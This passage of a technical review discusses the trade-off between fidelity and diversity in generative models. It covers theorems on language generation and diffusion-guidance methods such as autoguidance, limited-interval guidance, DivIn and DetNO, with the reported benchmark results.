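Another option is to tolerate some invalid output, and Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) worked out how much in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*. They build on a weaker notion of breadth, in which the valid strings are ranked. A generator's score is the share of the top-ranked strings that it eventually outputs, taken at its lowest in the long run as more of the ranking is counted. The best guaranteed score is 1/2, since the adversary can always reveal the other half first. A generator with unlimited time for each string can reach 1/2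 and eventually stop making mistakes.

Ganju and colleagues added deadlines, so that the string ranked i counts only if it appears by step D(i). They proved that for some lists of candidates, every generator that eventually stops making mistakes scores 0, whatever the deadlines. A score of 1/2 is possible again if the generator may keep producing invalid outputs at a rate that shrinks towards zero and D(i) grows faster than linearly.

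Suppose D(i) = i², so the string ranked 1,000th is due by step 1,000,000. The rate of invalid output after t steps must then be at least on the order of 1/√t, which is one output in a thousand over the first million steps, up to a constant factor. A small and falling error rate therefore restores half of the variety on time, but not full coverage.

### The theorems and language models in use

Consistency and breadth depend only on which strings a generator can produce. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a language model at T = 1 can in principle write any text, which gives it perfect breadth and no consistency. A model that uses the river metaphor 90% of the time and the thief metaphor 4% of the time can produce both. The theorems do not cover these proportions, which temperature and tuning change.

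The impossibility result also requires infinitely many candidate languages. With a finite list, a generator can eventually have both properties. The result is about the hardest language on the list, and nobody knows whether learning from human text resembles that case. Finally, a poem or a product name may have no fixed set of valid answers.

The theorem also does not quantify the trade-off. It rules out only the combination of perfect fidelity and perfect diversity, so a model that makes one error in a million and misses one valid text in a million would not violate it. Kalavasis and colleagues list as an open problem the shape of the Pareto front, meaning how much of the language a generator must miss at a given rate of invalid output.

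## Can both be improved at once?

Several methods raise diversity with almost no loss of fidelity, and a few improve both, but none of those described below makes a model match its data.

It is hard to tell whether a new method improves the front or only moves along it. The classifier-guided ImageNet model described earlier had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.46 at a guidance scale of 2, and 0.80 and 0.53 at a scale of 1. A method that takes the model from the first pair of values to the second achieves only what lowering the scale would, but one that reaches 0.83 and 0.53 has improved the front. A fair test therefore compares whole curves over many guidance scales, but many papers compare methods at a single scale.

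### Steering away from a weaker model

Ordinary guidance pushes samples away from the unconditional prediction. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) argue in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* that this push has two effects, only one of which necessarily reduces variety.

Karras and colleagues argue that training penalises a diffusion model heavily for leaving out any part of the data, so a network of limited capacity spreads its probability too widely and makes some broken images. They trained a small network on a branching two-dimensional shape, and its unguided samples included many points far from any branch. Ordinary guidance at γ = 4 removed these points but also left whole branches without samples.

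The outliers disappear because the unconditional model is worse than the conditional one. It has to cover every class, and it usually gets only a small part of the training. For the small version of EDM-2, the FID is 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without them. The worse model's distribution is more spread out, so pushing samples away from it mostly moves them towards the data. The emptied branches come from the other effect, which pushes samples away from images in general.

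Autoguidance keeps only the inward push. It replaces the unconditional model with a smaller, less trained version of the main model that has the same condition and the same training data:

D = γD_main + (1 − γ)D_weak

Here D is a network's estimate of the clean image. The formula for guided Gaussians given earlier, v(v/u)^(γ−1), shows how this can work. Suppose the true variance is 1, the main model has learned 1.1, and the weak model has learned 1.21. At γ = 2, the guided variance is 1.1 × 1.1/1.21 = 1, which matches the true variance. If the guide were instead an unconditional model of variance 2, the guided variance would be about 0.6. Autoguidance can still overshoot, since at γ = 5 the variance falls to 0.75. And if the weak model's variance were too small, at 0.9, guidance at γ = 2 would increase the variance to 1.34.

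The two models must make the same kind of mistake for guidance to help. Karras and colleagues tested this by deliberately damaging a good model. Randomly switching off 5% of its units (dropout) raised its FID from 2.56 to 4.98, and switching off 10% raised it to 15.00. Guiding the 5% model with the 10% model brought the FID back to 2.55. Damaging both models with extra input noise instead gave a similar result. When one model had dropout and the other had extra noise, guidance did not help at any scale.

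### Guiding only in the middle

In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) keep the unconditional model but use guidance only at middle noise levels, with γ = 1 elsewhere. In a one-dimensional example with exact denoisers, guidance at γ = 6 at all noise levels almost wiped out one of two clusters, and switching it off at high noise levels restored both. This fits the three-stage account described earlier, in which early guidance reduces variety the most. Guidance made little difference at low noise levels, so leaving it out there mainly saves time.

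The table gives results on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels. Each entry is the best value after a search over guidance scales and other settings, first for FID and then for the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features.

| Guidance | EDM-2, small | EDM-2, largest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 / 68.6 | 1.91 / 42.8 |
| Ordinary | 2.23 / 52.3 | 1.81 / 33.1 |
| Middle noise levels only | 1.68 / 46.3 | 1.40 / 29.2 |
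| Autoguidance | 1.34 / 36.7 | 1.25 / 24.2 |

Comparing each method's best values is fairer than comparing methods at one shared scale, but it still gives only one point per method, and both distances mix fidelity with diversity. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues ran a better test of limited-interval guidance, raising γ from 1 to 4 in steps of 0.1 and drawing precision–recall curves with and without the restriction. The restricted version's better distances came mainly from higher recall, with little change in precision, which is good evidence that the restriction moved the precision–recall front.

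Karras and colleagues left measuring precision and recall to future work. Their sample images show more varied compositions than ordinary guidance gives, and an FID as low as 1.25 would be hard to reach if the model missed much of the data distribution. Autoguidance also works on unconditional models, and cut the FID of the small one from 11.67 to 3.86.

The extra training is small, at 3.6% for the small model and about 11% for the largest. The larger obstacle is that developers of big text-to-image models seldom release early snapshots of smaller versions, and they may change the training data partway through, which would make the two models' errors differ. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes running the main model twice per step, once normally and once with dropout on, and using the second prediction as the weak guide. It is not obvious that this should work, because Karras and colleagues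 got no benefit from guides made by degrading a finished model. They attributed this to the artificial fault not matching the model's real ones.

Jin and colleagues tested a schedule in which γ rises to a peak in the middle of sampling and then falls. They compared it with ordinary guidance at four scales, using ten denoising steps. They measured quality with ImageReward, a score from a network trained on human preferences.

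| γ | Ordinary guidance, quality / diversity | Middle noise levels only | Rising and falling schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 / 1.07 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.86 / 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.81 / 1.10 | 0.69 / 1.07 | 0.94 / 1.16 |
| 7 | 0.55 / 1.11 | 0.73 / 1.12 | 0.95 / 1.20 |
| 9 | 0.22 / 1.08 | 0.72 / 1.16 | 0.93 / 1.22 |

(One of their tables marks lower diversity as better, but the text and the other table treat higher as better.)

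At γ = 5 and above, the schedule beats every setting of ordinary guidance on both measures, so it improves the trade-off between them. Limited-interval guidance does not, since ordinary guidance at γ = 3 has a higher quality score than limited-interval guidance reaches at any setting. The diversity score may be unreliable, though. Under ordinary guidance it rises between γ = 3 and γ = 7, where variety normally falls, and colour saturation nearly doubles over the same range, so the score may reflect distortions rather than variety. Part of the schedule's advantage comes from the small number of steps. At γ = 9, its lead in diversity over ordinary guidance shrinks from 0.14 with ten steps to 0.03 with twenty.

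### Changing the condition, the batch or the starting noise

Other methods leave guidance unchanged. *CADS* (2023) adds random noise to the numerical form of the prompt or class label. The noise is strong at the start of sampling and fades to zero, so the prompt or label constrains the layout less but still shapes the finished image. Particle guidance generates a batch of images together and, at each step, moves each image away from the ones most similar to it.

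DivIn, the method in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, changes only the starting noise. For a given noise x, the network predicts the final image once with the prompt and once without it. The distance between the two predictions, U(x), measures how hard the prompt pulls from that starting point. Across 1,000 prompts, those with a higher average U produced less varied images (a rank correlation of −0.4). DivIn therefore favours starting points where the pull is weak, by drawing x from a density proportional to

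exp(−τU(x)) × exp(−‖x‖²/2)

The second factor is the usual bell curve, and τ sets how far the density departs from it. Sampling this density exactly would be slow, so DivIn takes only one step of the Langevin dynamics described earlier. Without the random noise in that step, recall fell from 0.569 to 0.541.

The researchers compared all these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 10,000 images of ImageNet classes at a guidance scale of 7.5. The table shows the mildest and strongest settings they tried for each method.

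| Method | Recall | Precision | Vendi score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 0.503 | 0.831 | 4.27 | 16.7 |
| Particle guidance, mild | 0.502 | 0.835 | 4.40 | 16.6 |
| Particle guidance, strong | 0.491 | 0.826 | 4.62 | 23.2 |
| CADS, mild | 0.525 | 0.831 | 4.40 | 16.2 |
| CADS, strong | 0.585 | 0.814 | 4.83 | 16.5 |
| Middle noise levels only, wide interval | 0.564 | 0.826 | 4.59 | 15.5 |
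| Middle noise levels only, narrow interval | 0.603 | 0.810 | 4.86 | 15.7 |
| DivIn, mild | 0.528 | 0.837 | 4.42 | 16.4 |
| DivIn, strong | 0.591 | 0.811 | 4.76 | 16.0 |

Particle guidance raised the Vendi score but not recall, so its images differed more from one another without covering more of the real photographs. The strong setting also made FID much worse.

The other three methods all gain recall with no clear loss of precision in their mild forms, and give up precision for further recall in their stronger forms. At a precision of about 0.826, recall is 0.553 for CADS, 0.564 for limited-interval guidance and 0.573 for DivIn. Results varied by about 0.01 between repeated runs, so these differences are too small to show which method is best. Adding DivIn to limited-interval guidance raised recall from 0.564 to 0.576 at the same precision, also within the noise.

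The table doesn't show how ordinary guidance would do at a lower scale. The researchers did vary the scale from 3.5 to 7.5 and found DivIn's images more diverse at every value. But lowering the scale raises recall by itself, so a gain in diversity at equal scale doesn't establish a gain at equal precision. They drew their fronts by varying each method's own strength with the guidance scale fixed, so the fronts don't show the effect of lowering the scale either.

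Results on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium favour the simplest method, limited-interval guidance. With four images per prompt, ordinary guidance had a Vendi score of 1.81 and an ImageReward of 0.542. Limited-interval guidance reached 1.96 and 0.524. DivIn at its strongest reached 1.93 and 0.471, and CADS reached 1.98 and 0.445. Among the settings tested for the three alternatives to ordinary guidance, only DivIn's weakest raised both scores, to 1.86 and 0.552, but the rise in ImageReward was no larger than the variation between runs. DivIn also took about 11% longer per image, while limited-interval guidance added no time.

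### Maximising the volume of a batch

*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* criticises methods that push images apart pair by pair, because a set of images can be redundant in ways that barely affect a sum over pairs. Its method, DetNO, also adjusts the starting noise. It predicts the final images from the noise in a single step, builds a matrix S of the similarities between the predictions, and changes the noise to increase the log-determinant of S. The determinant is the squared volume that the batch spans in feature space, so it falls to zero when one image's features are a linear combination of the others'.

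If every pair in a batch of three images has a similarity of 0.5, the similarities add up to 1.5 and the determinant is 0.50. If two of the images are near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the third, the sum is still 1.5 but the determinant is 0.17. The determinant also gives a stronger incentive to separate images that are already very similar. For two images with similarity s it equals 1 − s², and its logarithm falls at a rate of 2s/(1 − s²) as s rises. That rate is 1.3 at s = 0.5 and 19.5 at s = 0.95, whereas a plain sum of similarities changes at the same rate for every s.

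A second term, with weight λ, keeps each prediction close to the original one. Without it, the method produced cartoon-like renderings and corrupted colours.

| Model | Recall, before → after | Precision | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.606 → 0.681 | 0.701 → 0.674 | 0.109 → 0.109 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.668 → 0.695 | 0.662 → 0.655 | 0.778 → 0.744 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.522 → 0.544 | 0.626 → 0.643 | 1.050 → 1.011 |

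Recall rose for all three models, but precision rose only for Stable Diffusion 3, where ImageReward fell. The researchers drew quality–diversity curves by varying λ while keeping the guidance scale fixed. The comparison therefore shows that DetNO offers a usable range of settings, but not whether ordinary guidance could match some of them.

Methods like DetNO have no natural target for how varied the samples should be. In a two-dimensional test, eight inner clusters held 80% of the data and eight outer clusters held 20%. Ordinary guidance produced samples only in the inner clusters, while DetNO produced samples in all sixteen. But DetNO's determinant does not limit the outer clusters to 20% of the samples.

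### When raising entropy is safe

Farnia and colleagues give a theorem about how far diversity should rise. It concerns the set C of all distributions whose Vendi score is at least a chosen threshold. If the data distribution P is in C and the model's distribution Q is not, then the member of C nearest to Q is no farther from P than Q is.

The proof is geometric. The entropy behind the Vendi score is concave, so any mixture of members of C is also in C, which makes C convex. If a point lies outside a convex set, the lines from its nearest point in the set to the outside point and to any other point in the set meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. In the triangle formed by Q, its nearest point in C, and P, the side from Q to P is therefore the longest. The theorem covers kernel distances, which compare average features, and also the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a matching definition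 of "nearest".

The condition that P lies in C is essential. Suppose real pictures are 80% dogs and 20% cats, with nothing in common between the two kinds, and the model makes 90% dogs. The Vendi scores are 1.65 for the data and 1.38 for the model. Requiring a score of at least 1.6 moves the model to about 82% dogs, much closer to the truth. Requiring at least 2 moves it to 50%, three times as far from the truth as it started, because the data themselves score below 2.

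The score of real samples can serve as a safe threshold. It tends to understate the diversity of P, so P will usually lie inside C. But the theorem guarantees only that the distance won't grow, and it applies only to the exact nearest distribution. Farnia and colleagues used approximate projections.

In one of these, they generated a fixed set of images and chose a weight for each one to raise the Vendi score while keeping the weighted set close to the original.

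| Generator | Vendi score, before → after | Fréchet distance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Projected GAN, faces | 194 → 237 | 586 → 563 |
| Latent diffusion, faces | 210 → 248 | 223 → 214 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | 886 → 947 | 404 → 386 |
| Latent diffusion, ImageNet | 889 → 919 | 124 → 106 |

The paper's text describes modest increases in the Fréchet and kernel distances, but its table shows that both fell for all four generators. The table is more reliable, and it agrees with the theorem. The fall in distance to real test images is more informative than the rise in Vendi score, because the weights were chosen to raise the Vendi score, while the procedure never used the test images. However, reweighting can't add a kind of image that the generator never makes.

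The other approximation acts during sampling, nudging the unfinished image away from a stored set of earlier images at every tenth step to raise the Vendi or RKE score. In DiT-XL-2, the RKE version raised recall from 0.11 to 0.16, coverage from 0.64 to 0.74 and precision from 0.94 to 0.96, and lowered the Fréchet distance from 422 to 320. But the starting point was poor. A recall of 0.11 with a precision of 0.94 is typical of strong guidance, and Farnia and colleagues do not compare the result with that of simply weakening the guidance. Even after the nudging, the Vendi score was 751, against 1,748 for real images.

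### Discarding samples

A model's operator can also generate more images than needed and discard some. Astolfi and colleagues found that filtering images by how well they match the prompt moved the Stable Diffusion models along their fronts. Rejection sampling instead keeps each sample with a probability that depends on P/Q, the ratio of its probability in the data to its probability under the model. A GAN's discriminator can estimate this ratio.

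The dog model from the section on measurement makes beagles with probability 0.5, collies with 0.3 and five-legged dogs with 0.2, while the data contain beagles, collies, poodles and terriers in equal shares. Discarding every five-legged dog keeps 80% of the images and raises maximum precision from 0.8 to 1 without lowering maximum recall. Discarding 40% of the beagles as well makes beagles and collies equally common, and keeps 60% of the original images. This filtering raises fidelity without reducing diversity, so it moves the trade-off front. However, the model still makes no poodles or terriers, and it must generate 1.67 images on average for each one kept.

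The proportion of images discarded can be much higher. If a model makes crowd scenes a tenth as often as it should, restoring their proper share means keeping at most one image in ten. Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, therefore set a budget, which limits the average number of images generated for each one kept. They give the acceptance rule that brings the remaining samples as close to P as the budget allows, and prove that it is optimal for every f-divergence. With a budget of two, the share of crowd scenes can at most double. They also build the rule into training, so that the generator learns to produce samples suited to this selection.

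In practice the result depends on how accurate the estimate of P/Q is. Filtering with a discriminator that cannot detect a fifth leg will keep images of five-legged dogs. A diffusion model has no discriminator unless someone trains one.

### Tests on something the method does not optimise

Several of these methods raise a score that is close to their own objective. DetNO spreads a batch out in feature space, and its main evidence is the batch's Vendi score. Entropy guidance raises the Vendi score directly. Such evidence is weak, because particle guidance raised the Vendi score without raising recall.

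Human raters would be a more independent check, but the comparisons of DivIn and DetNO use automatic scores such as ImageReward instead. These are computed for each image separately, so they can show a loss of quality but not a gain in variety.

The DetNO paper includes a practical test in which image classifiers were trained on a few real photographs per class plus 16 generated images per class, for 37 breeds of pet and 200 species of bird. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten random choices of photographs.

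| Training images | Pets, 1 photo per class | Pets, 8 photos | Birds, 1 photo | Birds, 8 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 17.6 | 65.4 | 8.2 | 47.0 |
| With ordinary generated images | 52.2 | 71.8 | 24.6 | 50.9 |
| With images from a contrastive method | 51.7 | 71.4 | 24.5 | 50.7 |
| With DetNO images | 54.2 | 71.8 | 26.3 | 51.8 |

The contrastive method, an earlier way of adjusting the starting noise, also raised the Vendi score of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but its images were no more useful for training than ordinary ones. DetNO's images raised accuracy by about two points when there was one real photograph per class. Most of that gain does not come from the determinant. Replacing it with a plain sum of pairwise similarities, and keeping everything else the same, lowered accuracy with one photograph by only half a point, to 53.7% for pets and 25.8% for birds. With eight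 photographs per class, DetNO's advantage was 0.9 points for birds and zero for pets.
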